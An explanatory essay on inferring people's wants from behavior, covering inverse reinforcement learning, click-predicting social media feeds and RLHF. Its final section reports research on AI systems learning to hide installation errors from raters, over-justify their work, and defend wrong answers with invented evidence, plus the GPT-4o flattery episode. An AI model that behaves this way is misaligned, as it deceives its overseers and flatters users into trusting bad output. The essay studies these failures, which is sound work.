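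Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity isn't enough, partly because the simplest account of a human brain may not divide into a planner and a reward function. It may instead have many parts, and people would then have to argue about which ones an assistant should serve and which it should correct for.

### Adding assumptions

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*. For Leo, we might assume that what people say calmly about their habits is better evidence of what they want than what they do with food in front of them. This leads to the weak-will explanation, which would be wrong if Leo loved chips, avoided buying them only to save money, and said yes because the person asking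 was his doctor.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this kind of judgment with Dennett's intentional stance, whose purpose is prediction. When we try to identify someone's preferences in order to satisfy them, we can't choose an explanation by how well it predicts behavior, because all four explanations of Leo predict his behavior successfully.

Researchers usually assume that people choose by the exponential rule. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far people can depart from such assumptions before the inferences fail. If the observer assumes that people always choose the best action, any departure can lead to a wrong answer. An observer who assumes the exponential rule still identifies the best plans for a person, in the setting where the observer watched them, if in every situation the person takes the best action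 more often than any other. Leo does not meet this condition, because he usually takes the worse action when chips are within reach, which is when he needs help. To rank all plans correctly, including the bad ones, the observer can be wrong only about β.

None of the standard assumptions tolerates a mistake about how much someone discounts the future or what their actions lead to. That result applies to inferences that have to be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate expected small mistakes to have smaller effects. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measured the errors and found that the inferences are highly sensitive to many plausible mistakes. It concluded that guaranteeing accuracy in real situations may be very hard.

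The assumption that works for an expert may also fail for a beginner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who knows only that someone is learning to act well, in the sense that their average regret goes to zero. In general, the observer can find out which action the learner prefers in each situation, but not how the learner ranks the others. If the observer assumes that the learner follows the exponential rule, there is a guarantee about the whole reward function, but a beginner would have to know the value of every action to follow that rule perfectly.

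Another approach is to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the appeal of this approach with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because it takes longer than expected. An AI system that wrongly assumed the student had an excessive preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

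The researchers tested the idea on 12 kinds of simulated people who moved around small mazes containing rewards and penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half of the 12 kinds also chose somewhat at random. The researchers assumed that each kind planned the same way in similar mazes, and trained a neural network to learn how. They also either told the network the rewards in some of the mazes or first trained it to imitate a perfect planner. They then used the rewards it inferred to plan new routes, and measured how much of the maximum true reward these routes earned.

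Learning the biases helped. The learned planners earned about 85 to 90% on average, compared with 80% for a network that assumed the exponential rule and 67% for one that assumed perfect choices. But the networks were only approximate planners, and this lowered their earnings more than learning the biases raised them. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning model earned 98%, against about 87% for the learned ones. The same exact model earned less than 9% when the person sometimes chose at random, because its assumption of perfect planning was then wrong.

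Shah and colleagues also trained a version without either aid. It predicted the perfect planner's moves in new mazes better than any other version, getting 72% right against 64% for the next best. Yet the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% for all 12 kinds of people. This suggests that the network had put everything it learned into the planner and nothing useful into the reward function, much like the indifferent explanation of Leo. The people were simulated and the researchers chose their biases, so the percentages may not carry over to real users. But the experiment shows that the problem in the theorem can arise in ordinary machine learning, without anyone trying to construct a contrived explanation.

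Irrationality can make wants easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with rewards of different sizes on either side of it. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward they preferred, so their choice would not reveal their preference. An optimist would take the risk and head for the larger reward, so an observer who knew the person was an optimist could infer their preference.

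### Looking inside the person

An observer could also use evidence other than behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she stays in the game. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. These wants are opposites in this game, but they lead to the same action. If we could observe Alice's reasoning, we might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence, and infer what she wanted.

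The method works only if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for. In a computer program, a variable might be named "chance of winning", though the name could be misleading. Brain states have no labels, so anyone interpreting Alice's brain would need assumptions about what its states mean.

Real observers also know much less than the observer in the theorem, because they see people only in some settings. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how this affects prediction in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They wrote about AI agents, but their argument applies to anyone who acts on beliefs about how the world works. They assume that the agent chooses what it believes will best achieve its goals, that the observer can measure what the agent is trying to achieve, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where it is observed.

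In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The observer wants to know which it would choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The researchers construct two sets of beliefs that fit everything the observer has seen but disagree about which treatment is better for these patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system may believe that the second treatment is up to 0.8 better or up to 0.4 worse. In other cases, the observed behavior rules out some choices. To predict the rest, the observer needs to know more about what the agent believes.

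### Wants about things that behavior doesn't reach

In the theorem, the observer has already listed the situations that the person might care about, so the true reward function is among the observer's candidates. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it is hard even to get the true reward function onto the list of candidates. People mostly care about things like other people, trees and cars, which they don't observe directly but infer from what they see and hear. These parts of a person's picture of the world are called *latent variables*. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, these variables refer to in the real world.

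He imagines an AI system that has someone rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person would hate that world, but ranks it as highly as the others because the pictures don't show the killing. In a few other worlds, mass graves appear in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those low. The system may conclude that the person wants to keep genocides out of the news. It would have learned to predict the rankings, but not that the person cares about the victims.

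Wentworth's argument applies even to a perfectly rational person who cares about the happiness of strangers they will never meet or affect. None of their choices makes any difference to those strangers, so their behavior can't show how much they care. The same is true of someone who hopes that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere.

Some things people care about may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an assistant with an accurate picture of the world has nothing to apply that wish to. An assistant that adopted the person's own picture would understand the wish but make worse predictions. Wentworth thinks many cases are easier. Trees, for example, form a pattern that even an alien could discover, because examining one tree helps predict others. This is close to Dennett's view of real patterns, and it gives some reason to hope that a good predictor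 would learn many of the variables people care about.

A system that predicts only actions on a screen may have no such variables. It can represent that Leo opens a message from his sister without representing that he wants her to be well. It might learn to represent his wish in training if doing so helped predict what he does next, and it would then have part of an implicit model. But the designers would still have to find the right variable inside the system and make the assistant act on it.

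### Mental-state models need assumptions too

The theorem is as much of a problem for explicit models as for behavior predictors. In the kitchen example, the 92% probability that the woman wanted an orange depended on assumed probabilities that she would walk to the basket. If we keep the beliefs, the desires and Bayes' rule, but put a minus sign in front of β so that she tends to choose the worse option, each of those assumed probabilities becomes 1 minus its old value. The same walk now gives a 68% probability that she wanted an apple. Nothing she did shows that the first calculation is right. We prefer it because we assume that people usually try to get what they want.

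An explicit model has the advantage that its designers must write this assumption down, so other people can examine it and test it against what users say on reflection. In an assistant that uses a behavior predictor, the assumption is built into whatever turns predictions into actions. SleepWalk acts as if people want whatever they are about to do, though its designers never had to state this.

Even a correct model of Leo's wants and weaknesses wouldn't establish how far an assistant may go in helping him. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person isn't fully rational, an assistant that only maximizes that person's reward function can get more reward by taking over the person's decisions. It might lock the kitchen cupboard and ignore Leo when he asked for the key. Their description of a person as a planner and a reward function has no term for self-determination, so designers would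 have to add one or give the assistant a separate reason to accept being overruled.

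## Social media feeds that predict clicks

Social media companies use the behavior of billions of users to infer what those users want. Facebook alone had 2.9 billion monthly users by early 2023. Feeds are the largest deployed systems designed to serve people by predicting their behavior, and researchers have compared what these feeds show with what users say they want.

### How a feed ranks posts

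X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, along with posts from elsewhere that resemble what the user has engaged with. A neural network then estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions on each post. Most of these suggest interest, such as liking the post, replying to it or lingering over it. A few suggest annoyance, such as muting the author or reporting the post, and these have negative weights. The system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

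score = Σ weight × P(action)

After some adjustments, for example to avoid showing too many posts by one author, the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. Twitter released an earlier formula in 2023, a step that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes as a first for a major platform. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like counted half as much as a repost, while a reply counted as much as 27 reposts. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 0.2% chance of replying. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.054, or about 0.11. An insulting post about politics might have a 2% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a repost and a 3% chance of a reply. It scores 0.83 and ranks far above the photo, even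 if the only reply the user would write is an angry one.

X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, so the network has no built-in variable for what the user wants or believes. The network may have learned an implicit model of these, but the score uses only its predictions of the user's actions. The weights on those predictions reflect the company's assumptions about what people want, because someone had to decide that a reply is a good sign and a block is a bad one.

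Blocking also shows how a user can correct a feed. If the network predicts that a user will block an author, that only lowers the post's score. Once the user blocks the author, a separate filter removes all of that author's posts, whatever their scores.

### The smart pantry and the tired radiologist

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) argues that engineers often predict behavior when they want to know about a state of mind. It calls this an *inversion problem* because the engineers have to work back from the behavior to the mental state that produced it. Its main example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that watches what its owner eats and orders more of it. The manufacturer earns money only if owners like the pantry in the long run, so it has an incentive to serve them well.

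The pantry always keeps milk in stock, and it finds new foods that the owner enjoys. But the owner can't resist Doritos when they are within reach, and used to limit the problem by buying only a few small bags. The pantry orders large bags, and then more of them, because the owner keeps finishing them. Its predictions are correct, but the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to. In effect, the pantry orders as if the greedy explanation of Leo and his potato chips were true of its owner.

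Kleinberg et al. compare behavioral data to sonar. A submarine commander can't see outside and has only a record of how long each sound takes to come back. To turn those times into distances, the commander needs to know how fast sound travels, which depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. If it travels at 1,500 meters per second, an echo that returns after two seconds came from something 1,500 meters away. Someone who didn't know the speed could learn from millions of echoes to predict the next one and still not know how far away anything was. Clicks pose an added difficulty because they seem to need no interpretation.

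This is why Kleinberg et al. think that more behavioral data won't solve the problem. More records of meals will help the pantry predict what its owner eats, and its engineers will test those predictions against later meals, but neither the predictions nor the test accounts for regret. The theorem about planners and reward functions leads to the same conclusion even for unlimited data. Giving the pantry several goals to balance doesn't help either. A navigation app can balance driving time against fuel use because it has data on both, but the pantry has no data on what its owner would rather have eaten.

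The missing mental state can also be a piece of knowledge. Engineers who build systems to read X-rays seldom have independent proof of what was wrong with each patient, so they usually train the system to predict what a radiologist would say. But radiologists get tired, and some studies suggest that they make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A hospital wants the radiologist's expertise, but a perfect predictor would also copy those errors. As far as Kleinberg et al. knew in 2023, no such system accounted for fatigue, and developers didn't usually record how long the radiologist had been working.

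Recording the hours would help, because the system could then predict what the radiologist would have said early in the shift. The system would still be predicting behavior, but its designers would have used a fact about people to choose which behavior to predict. Other errors would need other corrections. For example, after several healthy patients in a row, a radiologist may feel that a sick one is due, and this can happen at any hour.

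### What users say they want

In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues looked for this kind of gap on Facebook. People tend to favor their own group more when they choose quickly, and they scroll through friends' posts faster than they choose new friends. The researchers therefore expected more bias in News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, than in People You May Know, which suggests new friends.

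In a US study, 662 Facebook users shared their screens with interviewers on a video call. The interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in each user's News Feed and the apparent race of each poster, and the users rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each poster's posts. For 436 of the users, the interviewers also went through 60 friend suggestions in People You May Know. Users gave similar ratings to posts by friends of their own race and by other friends. But when two posts had the same rating, News Feed ranked the one by a friend of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers detected no such difference in People You May Know, and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

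They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed again favored the user's own group, by 1.11 places. The estimate for People You May Know was about a fifth of a place, but the sample was small and the true figure could have been as high as 0.84 places.

A difference of one place out of 60 is small, but the effect may build up as people respond to what they see first. Among 104 of the American users, people from the user's own group wrote 44.7% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the most recent ten posts the user had reacted to or commented on.

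Comparing the two rankings doesn't prove that haste is responsible, because they differ in other ways. For friend suggestions, users also rated how familiar each person was, which isn't the same as wanting to be their friend. In a laboratory experiment that isolated haste better, 981 people chose movies recommended by strangers whose names suggested their race and gender. People with five minutes and a racing countdown clock favored their own group by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for people with 15 minutes. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no clear favoritism in either condition. But in both experiments, an algorithm trained on the rushed choices favored the user's own group more than one trained on the slower choices.

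On Twitter, the gap depended on the kind of post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then saw these posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

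Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when its algorithm ranks posts by predicted engagement. Overall, readers in the study slightly preferred the algorithm's posts to the latest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the answers typically vary). For political posts, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political posts expressed far more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its posts in general left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

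Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same posts, about 20 per user, by the users' answers. It contained less anger and less partisanship than Twitter's ranking, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. On Facebook, by contrast, ranking by stated preference would have shown people more posts from friends in other groups. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their own political side even on reflection. They also caution that a platform would have far more than 20 posts to choose from, possibly including civil ones from the other side.

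More recent studies of X and other feeds have also found large gaps. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 X users with their answers to a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them, because people often engage with things that make them angry (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

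In a related project, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues let users set a slider for each value and then reordered their feeds. The new order had a correlation of only 0.06 with X's own, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Participants correctly picked which of two feeds reflected a chosen value 73% of the time, but only 62% of the time when the ranking combined several values. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults curated their own news feeds, which resembled an engagement-maximizing feed even less than random feeds did.

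The most direct way to test whether ranking a feed by people's stated preferences makes it better would be to give them such a feed for several months and then ask whether they were glad of it. The two-month field experiment in Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) came close. It compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less room to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. But the researchers chose what to reduce, so the experiment doesn't show how well a feed would work if its users' stated preferences determined the ranking.

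### A user with two selves

Platforms earn money from attention, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that these gaps can arise even on a platform that aims only to benefit its users. Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, an item makes the impulsive self want more, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

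The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self adds p/(1 − p) that the reflective self doesn't want. This gives:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

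net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows about the impulsive one, and doesn't open the app if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The user wants five items on average, and each gives a net benefit of 1. Every item after that gives no benefit and leaves the user worse off by 1. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish without making it better.

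| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items the user wants | Unwanted items | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 if the user opened the app | 0, because the user stays away | 0, instead of −4 |

Engagement nearly doubles from the first row to the fourth, while the benefit falls by four-fifths. When p reaches about 0.83, the user views ten items and gets no benefit. Any further increase in p makes the user quit, which could explain why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts. In this model, if the platform can change only p, engagement is always highest where the benefit reaches zero.

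If better content raises q from 0.8 to 0.875 while p stays at 0, the user views eight items and gets a benefit of 8. In the third row of the table, the user also views eight items but gets a benefit of only 2. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell these cases apart.

A survey could be used to estimate p. If users say they wanted to view five items but the platform recorded eight views, the three extra items imply that p is 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users a question like this, but they warn against simply minimizing regret, because people who never open the app have no regret. Some content is also more valuable and harder to stop viewing, so a better feed may involve a little overuse.

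The model is theoretical, and its numbers don't come from real users. It is also an explicit model, with its own risk of misspecification. It assumes that feeds should serve the user's reflective self, and that this self can estimate how much time the impulsive self will waste.

### Predicting survey answers instead

Instead of predicting clicks, a platform could ask a sample of users the next morning whether they were glad to have seen each post, train a network to predict their answers, and rank everyone's feed by those predictions. The network would still be predicting behavior, because answering a survey is behavior too.

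This is a strong reply to the inversion problem, and the critics of click prediction accept much of it. Agan and colleagues propose using a small survey to learn which kinds of posts people click on more than their ratings would suggest, then correcting the ranking for all users. Kleinberg et al. imagine the pantry's makers discovering that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while teenage athletes mind much less. The company could apply this finding to owners it had never surveyed. That would probably fix most of the pantry's problems without giving it a model of anyone's mind.

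But the company has to decide that regret counts for more than eating, and it can't learn that from the records of eating. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Similarly, Block's programmers could use a theory of Aunt Bertha to write a list that contained no theory. The people who chose the network's target would have relied on at least a rough model of the user, even though the network itself would have none.

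Choosing when to survey people involves a similar assumption. Someone who stayed up until three talking to an old friend online may regret it the next morning and be glad of it a year later. People's stated preferences can also conflict with each other. In the study of young adults, participants said they wanted politically diverse perspectives, but the feeds they curated exposed them to opposing views about as much as the engagement-maximizing feed did. A platform would have to choose whether to predict their general wish or their choices of particular stories.

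Platforms could avoid surveys by giving more weight to careful behavior, such as finishing an article, than to quick clicks. Kleinberg et al. think this would help, but not enough. Suppose the bias toward one's own group is 12 points when people linger over posts, 8 points when they like them and 6 points when they comment. The bias might fall to zero for fully considered choices, or it might level off at 5 points. We can't tell from the data which would happen, because they contain no fully considered choices. Extending the trend to those choices requires a mathematical model of how haste affects people's decisions, which is a theory of how minds work.

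The feed may also change people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 X users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), switching to the algorithm made people's opinions more conservative, while switching away from it had no comparable effect. A system that maximizes favorable survey answers could therefore succeed by finding posts that people want or by changing people until they want the posts it has. The answers would be equally favorable in both cases, so designers who prefer the first have to decide which changes in a person's wants are acceptable.

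Survey answers also depend on what people believe. Someone who reads a false story about a vaccine may sincerely say the next morning that they are glad they saw it, though they wouldn't be if they knew it was false. AI companies face a similar problem when they train language models on people's ratings. The platform could send some readers a correction, survey them again, and train the network to predict the later answers instead. For uncorrected stories, the network would have to generalize from corrected ones, or work out what the reader believes and how they would feel if they knew the truth.

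## Learning from human ratings when the rater sees only part of what happened

Companies that train chatbots on people's ratings mostly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People look at two outputs and choose the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each output a score, and the company then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that score well. For outputs A and B, the usual formula is

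P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

This is the exponential rule that Baker and colleagues used, applied to two options. If β is 1, an output that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons.

The reward model predicts raters' behavior and has no built-in variable for what they believe. Training then treats predicted approval as what people want, which is reasonable only if raters know what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which raters were mistaken about this. Researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and raters judged its attempts on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and approved.

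### Hiding failures and overproving success

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a system when raters see only part of what it does. A coding assistant may run many commands while its user sees only a short log. The user rates what they believe happened, but the reward model attaches that rating to what really happened.

Suppose an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. The rater values success at 1 and failure at 0. If the rater sees an error message, they know that the installation failed. If they see none, they think there is a 0.8 probability that it succeeded. For simplicity, the rater's score is the value they expect given what they believe. The assistant can log errors normally, hide them, or log them and also write a long report after every success. The report proves that the program works but wastes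 time that the rater values at 0.1.

| What the assistant does | Rating after a success | Rating after a failure | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs errors | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Hides errors | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Logs errors and writes long reports | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Hiding errors doubles the average rating without making any installation more likely to work, so RLHF will train the assistant to hide them. If the assistant can't hide errors, RLHF will train it to write the reports, even though the rater would be better off without the reports.

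Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*. The system gets higher ratings than it would under a reference plan, and raters overestimate its results by more. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 0.4. The second failure is *overjustification*, in which raters underestimate the system by less than under the reference plan, but the true value falls. The long reports remove an average underestimate of 0.1 but lower the true value from 0.5 to 0.45. Neither definition requires the system to intend to mislead anyone.

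These are the only two ways in which training on such ratings can go wrong, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. The reason is simple:

average rating − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training finds a plan with higher ratings than the truly best plan but a lower true value. Rating minus true value is then larger for this plan than for the best one. Raters must therefore either overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

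More suspicious raters wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, installing a graphics driver is worth 1, and installing a second package on top of it is worth another 10. A failed attempt at the second package subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the error. If the attempt works half the time, installing the driver and then trying the second package with normal logging is worth 3.5 on average. Hiding errors lowers that to 3, but a rater who thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure will rate it 4.5 on average. Training stops favoring concealment only if the rater puts that chance above five in six.

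Now suppose the second package installs successfully only one time in ten, and when the log shows nothing about it, the rater is 90% sure that a failure was hidden. The best plan is to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1, but the rater sees no log entry for the second package and scores this plan at −4.4. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to attempt the second installation with full logging. That plan is worth −2.5, but the rater prefers it because a visible failure looks better than a suspected hidden one.

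### Reading a rating as a report of a belief

A training system could avoid both failures if it knew what the rater believed. In the first example, each rating is an average of two values, weighted by the rater's beliefs:

rating = P(success) × value of success + P(failure) × value of failure

When the rater sees an error, they are certain the assistant failed and give a 0, so failure is worth 0. When they see no error, they think success is 80% likely and give 0.8. So 0.8 × value of success + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and success is worth 1. The system can now apply these values to the complete record of what the assistant did. A hidden failure scores 0 like any other, so hiding errors averages 0.5, the same as logging them. Long reports score 0.45, so the assistant no longer gains by writing them.

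The observer in the kitchen made the same kind of inference, working out what a person wants from their behavior and beliefs. Ordinary RLHF also relies on an assumption about beliefs, because every rating is interpreted as if the rater had correct beliefs about what happened.

Knowing the rater's beliefs may not be enough to work out what the rater values. The calculation depends on the assumption that a hidden failure is worth the same as a visible one. If people might value it differently, the assistant has to infer two unknown values from the rating of 0.8. Success could be worth 1 and a hidden failure 0, but success could also be worth 0.75 and a hidden failure 1, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 is also 0.8. An assistant that used the second pair of values would rather fail secretly than succeed. More ratings of silent logs wouldn't help, but a rater who saw the complete record of a hidden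 failure could show that the first pair is correct by rating it 0.

Lang and colleagues tested the method with simulated raters on four versions of their installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF learned a bad plan in all four. When the researchers included the raters' beliefs in the calculation, the system found the best plan in three. In the fourth it still hid errors, because the ratings left the values ambiguous. The values were also ambiguous in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

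### When nobody knows exactly what raters believe

These simulated raters had a probability for every possible sequence of events, which no real person has. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole. Each feature has a value to the rater, and the same values appear in two sums:

rating = Σ (amount of the feature that the rater believes is present) × (value of the feature)

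true value = Σ (amount of the feature that is really present) × (value of the feature)

If the training system knows what the rater believes about each output, it can solve the first equation for the rater's values and use them in the second. Suppose valid code is worth 2 to a rater and a security hole is worth −5. The rater reviews several pieces of code and misses the only hole, giving that piece a 2. These ratings contain no information about security holes, so a reward function that favors holes fits them as well as the true one, and training could produce insecure code. If the rater also reviews a piece whose hole they notice, they give it a −3. The system can then subtract the 2 for valid code to get −5 for the hole, which is correct even though the rater never noticed the first one.

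Lang and Forré prove that this works in general if the rater's beliefs about the examples are varied enough. More exactly, the true features of any output the system could produce must be a weighted sum of the features the rater believes the examples have. Raters can therefore make many mistakes, but they must sometimes notice each kind of problem that could occur. They must also see it in different combinations with other features, so that the system can separate its value from those features' values. Prior knowledge about what people value can make up for some missing examples.

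The model of the rater's beliefs can also be wrong. If a system assumed the rater had noticed both security holes, it would have two ratings, 2 and −3, for what it took to be the same features. The best fit would be halfway between them, at −0.5, which puts the penalty for a hole at 2.5, half its true size. Smaller mistakes may matter less. If the rater in the installation example were really 90% confident after a silent log and the system assumed 80%, it would value success at 1.125 instead of 1 and would still rank success above failure. Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that a correct model would leave no ambiguity about those values.

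Lang and Forré also show that the belief model doesn't have to match the rater's way of thinking. A substitute works if it can reproduce every combination of ratings and true values that the correct model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building a substitute from the internal activity of a capable AI model. One copy would read the complete record, and a second would read only what the rater saw. The second copy would either be instructed to think like a typical human evaluator or be an earlier, less capable version with blind spots similar to the rater's. Designers would find weights that predict the ratings from the second copy's activity, then apply the same weights to the first copy's activity to estimate the true value.

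In this proposal, designers would deliberately use an implicit model that includes the rater's beliefs. But an AI model that writes like a mistaken person may still represent the truth internally, and the method would then assume that raters knew things they didn't. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. They ran no experiments and left the theory of approximately correct substitutes to future work.

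Designers have an easier solution when raters lack information but would understand it if they had it. They can show the reward model only what the rater saw during training, then give it the complete record after training. In the installation example, the model would learn that an error message earns a 0 and no message earns 0.8. When it later found a hidden error in the complete record, it would give that a 0 too. As with the radiologists' working hours, one fact about the raters, what was on their screens, would improve a system that still only predicted behavior.

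### Persuasive answers and a flattering chatbot

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models more persuasive without making them more accurate. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write Python programs. They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew which outputs were correct.

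Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in the three training runs, but correctness barely changed. On reading questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41% of the answers before training and 65% afterward in one run, and 47% and 70% in the other. Acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and wrote less readable programs that could pass a rater's simple tests and still be wrong.

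These raters could see the whole program or answer but had little time to check it. The results therefore support Lang and Forré's broader point that feedback depends on what raters believe, even when they can see everything. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests because they had found that students usually wrote only two or three simple ones. This part of the experiment therefore shows what happens if training copies a known weakness of raters, but not how often it does so by accident. For the reading questions, the reward models learned from real people's judgments, including preferences submitted by users of a public chatbot-comparison site. The models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

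The following year, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and started restoring the previous version the next day.

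OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery specifically, and OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would let concerns about a model's behavior block future releases even when the numbers looked good.

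The incident is strong evidence that approval can be a poor guide to whether a chatbot serves people well, but weaker evidence for the mechanism that Lang and colleagues describe. A user who gets praise for a bad business plan may give a thumbs-up because they believe the praise is accurate, and a model of their beliefs would help with that. Another user may know it is flattery and enjoy it anyway, much as people click on posts they would rather not see, and correcting for beliefs would change nothing. OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish between these cases. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company blamed a focus on "short-term feedback" that neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests a third explanation, that users rated replies before they could know the consequences.

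### Giving raters more information

Designers could avoid modeling raters' beliefs by making sure those beliefs are correct. If raters see everything and follow the exponential rule, their choices determine the value of every sequence of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which plan is best. In the installation example, the company could keep a log that the assistant can't edit. This would be easier and more reliable than estimating how suspicious each rater is, and it is probably the right solution whenever the missing information is easy to show.

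Giving raters more information helps less when they can't evaluate it. Complete records may be too long to read or too technical to understand, and Wen and colleagues' raters made many mistakes about programs they could see in full. Extra time may not be enough either. One of the reward models for the reading questions learned from people who had no time limit, and training with it still raised approval without making the answers noticeably more accurate.

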